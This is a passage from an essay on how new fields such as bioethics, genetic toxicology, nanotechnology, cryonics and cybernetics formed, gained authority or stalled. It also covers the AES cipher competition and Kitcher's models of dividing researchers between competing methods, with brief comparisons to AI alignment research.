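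### The competition to replace DES

Cryptographers have no proof of this kind for the cipher used for most of the world's routine encryption. They trust it because so many of them have tried to break it without success.

The US government had adopted its predecessor, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. IBM designed DES with advice from the NSA, and neither would explain some of the design choices, so critics suspected a hidden weakness. The key was also so short that in 1998 a campaign group built a machine that found one in less than three days.

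In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers from any country to propose a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to publish their designs, explain their choices and give up royalties if they won. NIST accepted fifteen ciphers in 1998 and asked everyone to attack them, which the rival teams had both the skill and the motive to do. Cryptographers broke Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST reduced the field to five in 1999 and chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in 2000. Rijndael became the official standard in 2001.

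NIST thought three of the other finalists had a larger margin of security, but Rijndael was secure enough and ran fast on everything from smart cards to large computers. It had also won a poll of cryptographers at the last conference. Ten years after its adoption, the best known attack on the version with the shortest key was only about four times faster than trying every key.

The AES contest was less effective at exposing problems outside the cipher's design. NIST had assumed that table lookups take the same time whatever the value, and so would reveal nothing to an attacker who timed them. But in 2005 Daniel Bernstein recovered an AES key from a server by measuring how long it took to respond.

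### Choosing when to agree, and on what

Delbrück had to persuade only a handful of people, so the treaty was easy to arrange, but the group chose its seven phages before anyone knew how much phages varied. NIST held its competition after two decades of open research, when cryptographers had a good idea of which attacks to try. An early standard prevents more wasted effort, but it is also more likely to leave out something important.

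Methods of measurement are probably safer to standardise early than objects of study. The plaque assay also worked on phages that lie dormant, so researchers who moved on to lysogeny could keep using it. The Ames test later gave toxicologists a similarly cheap way to look for chemicals that cause mutations. Agreeing to study only the T phages, by contrast, ruled out research on lysogeny.

It must also be possible to fail a standard. Lipton recalls a colleague who wanted to prove that an operating system was secure and had written a formula defining security. Lipton showed him that every possible function satisfied the formula, so the proof would have shown nothing about the system. The colleague calmly replied that they would have to find another formula.

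Even a good standard can do harm if everyone has to follow it. Lwoff had his own laboratory in Paris and did not need Delbrück's approval to study a different bacterium. Koblitz was already a well-known mathematician when he criticised security proofs. A young researcher whose referees all expect the same kind of evidence has less freedom, which was part of Gentner's complaint about reviewers in cognitive science.

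## How did fields that study hazards and ethics gain authority?

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, and genetic toxicology is the study of chemicals that damage genes. Both fields grew quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, largely because hospitals, courts, regulators and companies needed judgements they could not easily make themselves. Researchers in both fields had to satisfy these institutions as well as their peers, whereas phage researchers and cryptographers set standards mainly for one another.

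### The vacuum in American medicine

By the 1960s, doctors faced difficult moral decisions because of new machines. There were too few dialysis machines for everyone whose kidneys had failed, and a ventilator could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working. Scandals added to the pressure. In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease.

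Other rich countries had the same machines, so the bioethicist Robert Baker asked why American doctors in particular lost control of medical ethics. His answer, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, is that they had abandoned the subject. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association (AMA) left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles. Mohr, in *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, explains that doctors had rebelled against leaders who used the association's old code to persecute rivals, including well-trained homeopaths. When judges and officials later wanted moral guidance, they turned to theologians, philosophers and lawyers because the AMA had little to offer.

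European medical associations had kept their authority. The Dutch association negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no part in any major decision. In Britain the National Health Service limited dialysis to younger patients without much public argument.

The comparison with Europe is the strongest part of Baker's case, because it shows that new technology alone did not produce a powerful new profession. Mohr finds the argument largely persuasive but complains that Baker never makes clear who belonged to "the medical profession" and that he says almost nothing about whether formal codes changed what doctors did. Baker's later book, *Making Modern Medical Ethics*, gives more credit to dissenters and whistleblowers, including civil rights leaders, feminists and doctors. Baker's two accounts are compatible, since critics are more likely to be heard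 when the official experts are silent.

### Two institutes and a report

The psychiatrist Willard Gaylin and the philosopher Daniel Callahan founded the first major bioethics institute, the Hastings Center, in 1969. Their money came from the Rockefeller Foundation, the National Endowment for the Humanities (a federal agency) and two private donors, one of them John D. Rockefeller III. The center hired researchers, invited visiting scholars and started what soon became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation gave $1.35 million for a second institute, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

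Muehlhauser estimates that early funders of medical ethics spent $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, no more than the Sloan Foundation spent on cognitive science. The money let a few dozen people work on the field full time, so specialists were available when the government wanted advice. After the Tuskegee scandal, Congress set up a commission on the ethics of research. Tom Beauchamp, an early recruit to the Kennedy Institute, was the main author of its Belmont Report (1978), which set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. He and his colleague James Childress also wrote a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

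Based on his reading, Muehlhauser thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its funders. He quotes two historians of the field who think it would probably have been "stillborn" without foundation and federal money. He also thinks the funders were lucky that their early efforts had such a large effect.

### Hospitals and medical schools

In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a coma, could have her ventilator withdrawn after consulting the hospital's "ethics committee". Heitman (1995), in *Institutional Ethics Committees*, traces the idea of consulting a committee to an article by a doctor, Karen Teel, which the judges misread as meaning that hospitals commonly had such committees.

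Hardly any American hospitals had an ethics committee when Youngner, Jackson and colleagues (1983) telephoned 602 of them for *Hospital Ethics Committees*, a survey published by a presidential commission. They found committees in 17 of the 400 hospitals with more than 200 beds (4.3 per cent) and in none of the 202 smaller ones, which suggested that about 1 per cent of all American hospitals had one. Seven of the 17 were in New Jersey.

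A hospital association survey found that the share of responding hospitals with committees more than doubled in two years, from 26 per cent in 1983 to 60 per cent in 1985. Baker presents the rise as starting from 4.3 per cent, but that figure comes from a different survey, by Youngner and colleagues. They counted only committees that could take part in decisions about individual patients, and rejected eight of the twenty-five that hospitals had reported.

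Hospital ethics committees gained authority partly because hospitals preferred them to federal oversight. In 1983 the federal government issued rules that treated withholding care from severely impaired newborns as discrimination against the disabled. Associations of hospitals and doctors went to court, arguing that local ethics review would be better. The AMA, which had opposed ethics committees, called for voluntary ones in 1984. The presidential commission had also published a model law for setting them up, though it wanted more research before anyone made them compulsory.

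Maryland made hospital ethics committees compulsory in 1987. In a survey two years later, 55 of 63 Maryland hospitals had one, compared with 29 of 114 in neighbouring Virginia. This is good evidence that a law can create demand. But 14 of 18 hospitals in the District of Columbia also had committees, so hospitals sometimes had other reasons to want one.

The organisation that accredits American hospitals then adopted its own standard, which required hospitals to have some "mechanism" for considering ethical issues. Hospitals had to comply to remain accredited and eligible for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Baker dates the standard to 1988, while Heitman says the organisation announced it in late 1990 and began to apply it in January 1992. Larger hospitals usually comply by setting up an ethics consultation service, according to *It's Worth What You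 Can Sell It for*, a survey of how clinical ethicists are employed. *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States* (2016) reports that every hospital with more than 400 beds had one by 2007. The standard came after much of the growth in ethics committees, so it probably did more to make them permanent than to start them. Heitman expected that committees set up mainly to comply would do little for some time.

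Medical schools changed almost as quickly. In 1972 none of the 94 schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, according to Baker, 84 per cent did. Publishers had seen no market for textbooks on the subject, so instructors used the one by Beauchamp and Childress. Students learned to discuss cases in terms of its four principles: autonomy, beneficence, justice and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm). The courses also needed teachers, and most medical schools now have professorial chairs in bioethics.

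### Geneticists turn to pollution

Genetic toxicologists had to do more to create demand for their work. *Chemical Consequences* (Frickel 2004) begins their history in 1941, when Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson discovered that mustard gas causes mutations. For more than twenty years, geneticists used such chemicals, called mutagens, mainly as tools for studying genes. Few tested whether chemicals in food, medicines or pesticides caused mutations. Auerbach said she saw no "fun" in such work because it would have meant testing chemists' hypotheses.

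In the late 1960s a small group of geneticists began to worry that everyday chemicals were damaging sperm and egg cells. Parents could pass this damage on, and it might remain in the population for generations. James Crow, one of the group, called it a possible "genetic emergency". The geneticists had little direct evidence of harm to people, but they thought waiting for more would be dangerous.

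Alexander Hollaender, the former head of biology at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, brought the group together, and early in 1969 they founded the Environmental Mutagen Society. Membership cost $10 a year and soon required no degree in genetics. The society grew from 87 members in June 1969 to 452 a year later. Federal support for basic research was falling, which gave geneticists at Oak Ridge another reason to take up work with a direct benefit to health.

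The new field developed in federal laboratories and had no university departments. The society did much of what a department would have done. The society ran short courses on testing methods, published a series of handbooks, and sponsored an information centre that collected data on mutagens and answered questions from anyone, including high school students. By 1976 researchers had founded eight sister societies and four journals.

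Frickel, whose theory with Gross appeared a year later, calls this a social movement of scientists, but its leaders took care to look impartial. They gave environmental groups information but would not join their campaigns, and a society committee advised against endorsing any laboratory or test. This made it easier for companies and federal agencies to support them. The society's Japanese counterpart had more trouble because left-wing parties were using environmental problems to attack the government.

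### A test that takes two days

Tens of thousands of chemicals were in use, and looking for inherited mutations in mice took months and cost a great deal. In the early 1970s Bruce Ames, a biochemist at Berkeley, developed a much cheaper test that used *Salmonella* bacteria. It works as follows:

1. The researcher starts with bacteria that have a mutation in a gene for making histidine, a nutrient they need to grow.
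2. The researcher mixes them with the chemical and an extract of rat liver, because some chemicals cause mutations only after the liver has altered them.
3. The mixture goes on a plate that contains only a trace of histidine, and stays there for about two days.
4. The researcher counts the colonies. A bacterium can form a visible colony only if a new mutation has restored its ability to make histidine.

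Some bacteria regain this ability by chance, so the researcher also needs plates without the chemical. Suppose these have about 20 colonies each and the treated plates have 200. If the number of colonies also rises with the dose, the chemical almost certainly causes mutations. Each plate holds roughly a hundred million bacteria, so the test can detect mutations that are far too rare to find in a few hundred mice.

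The Ames test's low price suited companies as well as regulators. A cancer study in rats or mice lasts two years, whereas a company could run the Ames test before spending much on developing a product. In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act. According to Frickel, the act included mutations in the testing requirements for new chemicals and so created "a formal market" for the field's knowledge. The Environmental Protection Agency issued standard test protocols two years later, and private laboratories took up the routine work.

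### How well did it predict cancer?

Ames argued in 1973 that "carcinogens are mutagens", meaning that chemicals that cause cancer generally do so by damaging DNA. In 1975 he and his colleagues reported that his test for mutations in bacteria had detected 156 of 174 known carcinogens, or 90 per cent. This suggested that the two-day test could largely replace two-year animal studies.

Later results were much less impressive. In 1987 Raymond Tennant and colleagues, working for the US National Toxicology Program, compared the test with two-year studies of 73 chemicals in rats and mice. The test detected only 20 of the 44 chemicals that caused cancer in the animals (45 per cent), and wrongly identified 4 of the 29 others as carcinogens. It agreed with the animal studies for 45 of the 73 chemicals, or 62 per cent. Three other laboratory tests did no better, and combining the tests helped little.

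The choice of chemicals explains much of the difference. Many of the carcinogens in the first comparison were powerful and already known to react with DNA. Other carcinogens work differently, for example by making cells divide more often, and a test for mutations will usually miss them.

A test this inaccurate can still help researchers decide which chemicals to study in animals. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new chemicals cause cancer. At the error rates Tennant found, the Ames test would flag about 170 chemicals, of which 45, or about 26 per cent, would be carcinogens, compared with 10 per cent of all 1,000. But the test would also miss 55 carcinogens, so a company could not treat a negative result as proof that its product was harmless.

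Regulators adopted the test before they had this evidence. That was defensible, since a rough screen was better than none and the early results were good. Researchers kept checking it. In an interview published by the US National Institutes of Health, a geneticist recalls three large international studies of how well short-term tests predict cancer, run from the office of Frederick de Serres, one of the society's early organisers. The greater risk with an unvalidated standard is that people forget it was provisional. Frickel writes that the predictive value of these tests was "initially overplayed", yet they became a standard way for regulators to screen chemicals for cancer risk.

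The founders had been more worried about future generations than about cancer. In 1966 a group of geneticists recommended a data registry, a screening programme, better tests and genetic monitoring of human populations. The first three largely succeeded, but monitoring made little progress. It was difficult and expensive, and cancer programmes often funded research on mutations. The geneticist H. J. Muller had complained in 1950 that such research should not be "a tail to the cancer kite".

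### Do these fields serve the people they oversee?

Critics of oversight often complain of capture, in which overseers come to serve the people they are supposed to watch. The early hospital committees provide some evidence for this. In the survey by Youngner and colleagues, doctors made up 57 per cent of committee members, only 19 per cent of committees let patients attend, and 60 per cent of chairs mentioned legal protection for the hospital and its staff as a benefit. Mohr makes a broader version of the complaint. In his reading of Baker, bioethicists succeeded because ideas such as brain death let doctors carry on with their work or, as "some would say", escape responsibility.

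Some evidence suggests that bioethicists were not simply doctors' servants. Many doctors resented them, partly because early bioethicists were more cautious about new treatments than doctors were. The committees mostly gave advice rather than binding decisions, and the presidential commission thought that the main alternative, going to court, was too slow, expensive and public. The survey also covered only seventeen committees, most of which handled about one case a year. But access was still a problem in 1995, when Heitman reported that most patients and families knew nothing about the committees, even in hospitals where they were well established.

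Genetic toxicologists took money from the companies whose products they tested, as some alignment researchers do now. Drug and chemical companies gave about $6,000 towards the society's second conference, in 1971, mostly in gifts of $200 to $500. Hollaender argued that companies would resist regulation less if they were involved from the start. Some academics objected, but Frickel found little sign of a lasting dispute. Not all the early activists ended up on the companies' side. Samuel Epstein became a fierce critic of the drug industry, and Marvin Legator helped communities near oil refineries document damage to their health. Ames, however, came to argue that synthetic chemicals were a minor cause of cancer.

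Another criticism is that early ideas become rules before anyone has examined them properly. Mohr says that the first bioethicists borrowed many of their answers from Christian, especially Roman Catholic, teaching and from democratic ideas about individual autonomy, without much thought about whether they suited modern medicine. Muehlhauser points out that bioethicists have since become more diverse and many are now openly utilitarian, judging actions by their consequences, but he thinks the early laws and court decisions still have an outsized effect. Similarly, by the 1990s most research by genetic toxicologists had shifted to how mutations happen rather than which chemicals cause them, but regulators still relied on the quick tests of the 1970s.

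## Why do some new fields stall or lose their name to others?

Bioethics and genetic toxicology grew because hospitals, courts and regulators needed them. Molecular nanotechnology, cryonics and cybernetics attracted publicity and devoted supporters, but none gained more than a few university departments. Most nanotechnology funding went to chemists and materials scientists who didn't share its founder's goal. Cryobiologists barred cryonicists from their professional society. Other fields absorbed the ideas of cybernetics.

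### Drexler's assemblers

Eric Drexler, a researcher affiliated with MIT, popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used it for his proposal to build tiny machines, called assemblers, that would hold reactive molecules exactly where a designer wanted them. Chemists, by contrast, usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. One design in *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) adds a carbon atom to a structure. A tip holds the atom by a double bond and pushes it into place until it bonds there. The tip then twists a quarter turn, which breaks half of the double bond, and pulls away to break the rest.

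Drexler expected assemblers to be extremely productive because smaller parts can work faster. He argued that if a factory's moving parts were made a million times smaller, they could work a million times as often, so the factory would make a million times as much relative to its weight. A factory that took eleven and a half days to produce its own weight in goods would need only a second after shrinking.

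The book promised manufacturing without pollution, near-immortality, and colonies across the solar system. It also warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth. Drexler had outlined the idea in a scientific journal in 1981, but his detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*, did not appear until 1992.

### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist at Rice University, said that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his work in nanotechnology. But he did not believe assemblers could work. In a 2001 article he argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of what they held.

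Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed any such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms would stay attached to their neighbours, much as they do when enzymes and ribosomes build the molecules of a cell. Smalley responded that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler had in mind an equally precise chemistry without water, Smalley added, chemists had failed to find it for centuries. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, only computers, conveyors and positioning devices. In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but seldom the right one. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably in this way was "very, very short".

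Only experiments could show how long that list is, and neither man had them. Drexler relied on calculations. Smalley's argument about water was weaker than it looked, since chemists had found in the 1980s that some enzymes also work in organic solvents. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place without using any liquid, but this was far from showing that a molecular factory could work. A National Academies committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of reactions of such a factory.

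The New Atlantis (2004), which was sympathetic to Drexler, said that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against him. That may have been true, but a chemist choosing what to work on also needs an experiment they can do within a few years and learn from even if it fails.

### Where the money went

Smalley had spent a decade campaigning for a national research programme in nanotechnology, and he feared that talk of its dangers would reduce public support. Michael Crichton had just published *Prey*, a novel about such dangers. Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," after reading thirty essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of which took self-copying robots for granted.

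President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. President Bush signed the law that gave it a statutory basis on 3 December 2003, two days after the exchange of letters appeared in print. Some accounts confuse the two events. Muehlhauser, for example, says that Bush created the initiative in 2003. Federal agencies had been spending the initiative's money for about three years by the time the letters appeared, so the exchange cannot have been what shut Drexler out.

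The news report *nano a gigantic label* (June 2003) found that little if any of the new money was going to the kind of project Drexler had envisioned. Mark Ratner, who had written an introduction to nanotechnology, said that scientists were doing chemistry, biology and materials science on a small scale and dressing it up with the name "nano". Critics now similarly complain that some AI companies present capabilities work as safety research.

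Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, argues that nanotechnology should not count as a new scientific field. Chemists could easily relabel their work as nanotechnology because they had always worked with objects of about the right size. When social scientists at Lancaster University asked Jones, a physicist, what would happen if the funding dried up, his first thought was that scientists would relabel their work again (*The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, Soft Machines). In Ireland, policy makers reorganised laboratories around nanotechnology, but the scientists in them largely kept the habits of their old disciplines.

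Rip and Voß, in *Umbrella Terms*, take the label more seriously. They point out that nanotechnology became institutionalised under its umbrella term, a name broad enough to cover many kinds of research, while competition among several labels left sustainability research only partly institutionalised. Both views can be right, because nanotechnology could have its own programmes and institutes even if researchers studying carbon nanotubes had few problems in common with those designing particles to deliver drugs. None of these writers shows how much of the funded research was old work under a new name, so the extent of the relabelling is uncertain.

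Drexler helped make the name "nanotechnology" worth having. Granqvist and Laurila studied American nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005 and found that a popular movement's stories had made people receptive to the idea before the scientists took it up. Because the public already knew the concept, outsiders kept intervening, and the scientists' boundary work had only a limited effect. According to The New Atlantis, lawmakers who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential were still imagining Drexler's version. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, call the question of whose research counts as nanotechnology "highly political", with consequences for funding and legislation. Drexler's publicity probably helped to raise money that went to other people.

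### Cryobiologists and cryonicists

Cryonicists freeze people who have just died, in the hope that future doctors will be able to revive them. Cryobiologists study how low temperatures affect living things, and have learned to store embryos and some tissues. Much of what historians know about the quarrel between them comes from one side. *Cold War* (Darwin, 1991) gives the most detailed account. Mike Darwin was a prominent cryonicist, and he warned readers that one of the war's "generals" was writing its history. Muehlhauser relies mostly on this account, and the sociologist Grant Shoffstall used Darwin's personal archive for his dissertation on early cryonics.

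Darwin says that cryobiologists and cryonicists were on good terms at first. In 1968 Arthur Rowe, later one of cryonics' sternest critics, gave practical advice by telephone to a group about to freeze its first patient. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, took a grant from cryonicists and wrote a column for their newsletter. By about 1970, colleagues were pressing cryobiologists to resign from a cryonics advisory board, and Karow believed he had lost a place on the editorial board of the field's journal because of his connections to cryonicists. Later in the decade the president of the Society for Cryobiology reportedly threatened to boycott a manufacturer unless it stopped selling storage vessels to cryonicists. Darwin's only source for this was a manager who wished to remain anonymous.

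The formal exclusion is much better documented. The Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995) let its governors, by a two-thirds vote, reject or expel anyone who practised or promoted "freezing deceased persons in anticipation of their reanimation". Darwin dates the rule to 1982 and admits that the members passed it by an overwhelming majority. An accompanying policy statement, reproduced in *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010), declared that "cadaver freezing is not science". In 1985 the society's board voted not to publish two abstracts by cryonicists about experiments on dogs. According to the minutes Darwin quotes, publication would be "detrimental to the Society"; they record no fault in the research.

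The cryobiologists had understandable reasons. The public often confused the two groups. In a 1986 letter to the society's lawyer, one of its directors complained that cryonics had no scientific validity, attracted the press and charged its clients money. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall, 2016) also describes a scandal in 1979, when nine abandoned bodies were found thawed and decomposed in a crypt at Chatsworth, California. The scandal cannot explain pressure that began around 1970, but it may well have contributed to the ban in 1982.

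The society dropped the rule in December 2017. Its 2018 statement still calls cryonics "an act of speculation or hope, not science" and says nobody yet knows how to revive a whole mammal after cryopreservation.

### Did tactics matter?

Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of molecular nanotechnology and cryonics had made similar mistakes. They sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of the scientists whose help they most needed. Those scientists resented the attention the advocates received, and some wrongly assumed that it had brought in a lot of money. The scientists then worked to keep the newcomers out. But Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether any of this slowed either field. Both may have failed to grow because their central claims were doubtful.

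The evidence that cryonicists' contempt for cryobiologists caused the damage is weak. Darwin says that cryonicists' criticism was mild and purely defensive until the mid-1970s, by which time many cryobiologists were already hostile. If he is right, the contempt was more a result of exclusion than its cause, but Darwin is a cryonicist himself and his account may favor his own side.

Publicity may do most harm when a field has nothing that sceptics can test. Clean meat received plenty of publicity without being harmed by it, but its advocates had a hamburger to show. Atomically precise manufacturing, Snodin and Kinniment's name for Drexler's goal, had no prototype, even though they counted any device with some part of the final technology's function as one.

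The two cases are also less independent than they seem. According to CASTAC's *Cryonics in the Cradle of Technocivilization*, Drexler met cryonicists through a group that promoted space colonies, and *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on cryonics. Cryonicists were counting on molecular machines to repair the damage from freezing. Scientists who distrusted one idea had a reason to distrust the other, so the two cases are weak evidence for any general rule about tactics.

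Darwin offers a more useful comparison with research on spinal cord regeneration. In the 1970s most doctors thought such regeneration was impossible, but people with spinal cord injuries raised money to study it, and the few scientists in the area gladly took it. These patients were only paying for research, whereas cryonicists were already freezing people. Several cryobiologists told cryonicists that they would have no objection to them if they stopped freezing people and supported basic research instead. Cryonicists could perhaps have kept these allies, but only by giving up the practice of cryonics.

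Doubtful feasibility probably explains most of the slow growth in both cases, because young scientists had little to gain by joining a field that might not work, however polite its advocates were. The advocates' tactics may have determined whether neighbouring scientists ignored the new field or opposed it.

### Cybernetics

Cybernetics had neither of these problems. During the Second World War Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, tried to design a device that would aim anti-aircraft guns by predicting a plane's path. The work led him to feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from a goal and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. In 1943 Wiener and two colleagues, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow, argued that purposeful behaviour in animals also works by feedback. A patient with damage to the cerebellum who reaches for a glass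 may swing past it and back again, much as a badly adjusted gun swings past its target.

Between 1946 and 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, paid for ten conferences on such ideas. Warren McCulloch, who had shown with Walter Pitts that networks of simplified nerve cells could carry out logical operations, chaired them. The regular members included Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann, and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Participants spent much of their time in discussion, often about whether a word such as "information" meant the same thing to an engineer and a psychiatrist. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, brought a machine that could learn its way through a maze.

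The Macy Foundation paid for meetings but not for posts, which the Sloan Foundation later funded in cognitive science. Members already had careers in mathematics, medicine or anthropology, to which they returned. They did not train students together, so in Mullins's terms they never grew from a network into a cluster. Wiener also broke with McCulloch in the early 1950s, and neither Wiener nor von Neumann attended the last conference.

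Other researchers could also use the ideas separately. Engineers adopted feedback and information theory, and Bateson, an anthropologist, applied feedback to family therapy, without either needing the other's expertise. Computer scientists had a rival name, "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy later wrote that he had chosen it partly to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Heinz von Foerster, who edited the conference proceedings, ran a laboratory for cybernetics at the University of Illinois from 1958, but it closed in the 1970s after losing its military funding.

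Cybernetics could support institutions if a government wanted them, as happened in the Soviet Union. Official writers there condemned it as a pseudoscience in the early 1950s, but it was in favour within a decade, and Moscow State University opened a faculty of computational mathematics and cybernetics in 1970. Much of the work at such institutions would have counted as computer science or applied mathematics in the West. "Cybernetics" had become an umbrella term, as "nanotechnology" later did in the United States.

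### Is absorption a failure?

If the aim is to spread useful ideas, cybernetics did very well. Feedback is a basic part of engineering, and today's neural networks descend in part from those of McCulloch and Pitts. A cybernetics department might even have slowed the spread of these ideas by giving its members a reason to keep others out of the subject. Some of Drexler's programme has survived too. In 2003 he recommended self-assembling molecules as a first step towards his factories, and DNA nanotechnology, which builds structures this way, is now a self-sustaining field.

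But other fields take only what helps with their own problems. Wiener wanted a single science of control in machines, animals and societies, but few people continued that project. In 1960 he also warned about the purposes people give to machines. Control engineers could design a system to reach a goal without asking whether it was the right goal, and no department was responsible for that question. When Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom took up the problem some forty years later, they had to start building a field for it almost from nothing.

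## When should a field settle on one approach, and when should it keep exploring?

When a field agrees on one approach, its members get more done, but they may neglect something important, as control engineers neglected Wiener's question about goals. Philosophers have built simple mathematical models to work out when this risk is worth taking, and social scientists have looked for the effects of agreement in millions of published papers.

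### Kuhn's essential tension

In 1959 Thomas Kuhn spoke at a conference in Utah on how to identify scientific talent. The psychologists there stressed divergent thinking, the freedom to explore different directions. Kuhn replied that creative science depends just as much on convergent thinking, and called the conflict between the two an "essential tension". Art & Organism's *The Essential Tension* describes an apparent paradox in which normal research rests on a settled consensus but eventually changes it. Kuhn explained that people who know exactly what to expect are the ones who notice when something has gone wrong. An astronomer with a precise prediction of a planet's position can spot a small error that a vaguer theory would hide.

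But commitment to a theory also makes the alternatives harder to see. Joseph Priestley believed that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. In one of Kuhn's examples, Priestley thought phlogiston had solved a puzzle, while Antoine Lavoisier, who was developing a rival chemistry, took the same result as evidence against phlogiston.

Kuhn denied that scientists choose between theories by following rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers took this to mean that science is irrational. Kuhn later gave a practical reason not to want a shared rule. A new theory needs years of work before most scientists can reasonably accept it. If all scientists followed the same rule, they would all change their minds at the same moment, and nobody would do that early work.

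"Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science", a chapter in a 2024 volume edited by K. Brad Wray, points out that Kuhn's argument assumes scientists work individually in isolated disciplines, as they often did in the past. A large field can divide the work between conservative and adventurous members, so not every member has to be both.

### How to divide a hundred researchers

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Philip Kitcher (1990) asked how scientists should be divided among competing theories. He imagined that an experiment by Lavoisier reduced the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist worked on the more probable theory, they would all have worked on phlogiston before the experiment and all have abandoned it soon afterwards. Kitcher thought this would be bad for chemistry, because somebody should be working on each theory when the evidence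 is so evenly balanced. He also thought geology was better off because a few people, such as Alexander du Toit, kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents.

One reply is that a chemist can believe one theory and work on another. Kitcher accepted the distinction but thought it didn't explain why someone who only wants to hold true beliefs would spend years on a theory that is probably false. Doing so is reasonable only if other people are already working on the likelier theory.

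Kitcher made the problem precise by imagining chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that any individual has a better chance with X-rays, so every chemist uses them, and they still haven't found the structure.

Suppose that 100 researchers can choose between method A and method B. If *n* researchers use a method, its chance of success is 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/20)) for A and 0.3(1 − e^(−*n*/20)) for B. With equal numbers of researchers, A is twice as likely to succeed as B. Both methods have diminishing returns, since the first 20 researchers give a method about 63 per cent of its maximum chance of success and 60 give it about 95 per cent. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the chances of success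 for A and B.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Chance at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 72 | 28 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

The hundredth person to join approach A raises the field's chance of success by about 0.02 percentage points, but the same person working alone on approach B would raise it by about 0.6 points. The best split is roughly 63/37, though it is barely better than 60/40, and even ten people on B provide about half of the possible gain. Having some people work on B therefore matters much more than the exact number.

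To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods could not both succeed. The best number of people on A is then (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/(2*k*), where *N* is the number of researchers, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the maximum chances that A and B succeed, and *k* measures how quickly each method's chance of success rises as more people work on it. With the figures above, *k* is 1/20 and the best number is 57.

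### Ambition as a substitute for planning

Nobody assigns most scientists to a method, and a researcher who compares A with B on their merits will choose A. Kitcher therefore considered people who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize. (When both methods can succeed, as in the example, suppose that each has its own prize.)

When all 100 researchers use method A, the more promising one, each has a 0.6 per cent chance of winning. The first to switch to method B would have a chance of about 1.5 per cent, so some people leave A. The switching stops at 72 on A and 28 on B, when each person has about a 0.8 per cent chance and would slightly reduce it by switching. The field then has a 67.8 per cent chance of success, compared with 68.2 per cent for the best possible split. Selfish researchers therefore do almost as well as a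 perfect planner, and better than high-minded researchers who all choose A.

This fails if a method needs a critical mass, a case Kitcher also studied, in which the first few people to work on a method achieve very little. Suppose that each method needs 30 people to reach its full chance of success, which is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. By his formula for this case, someone who leaves A to work alone on B has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of the prize, so nobody leaves. But if ten people move together, each has a chance of nearly 0.8 per cent. Others then have a reason to follow, and the field settles near a 67/33 split between A and B, with a 0.72 chance of success.

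Kitcher's solution relied on laboratory directors, who can move a whole group of students to a new method. A funder can do much the same by paying for a group instead of individuals. The Olin and Whitaker foundations did this when they funded centres and departments, although they were building up subjects rather than choosing between methods.

The best way to divide people between approaches also depends on the size of the field. With the original figures and independent methods, a field of fewer than about 25 people should put all of them on A, because each extra person helps A more than they would help B. A new field may therefore have good reason to concentrate on one approach at first and branch out as it grows.

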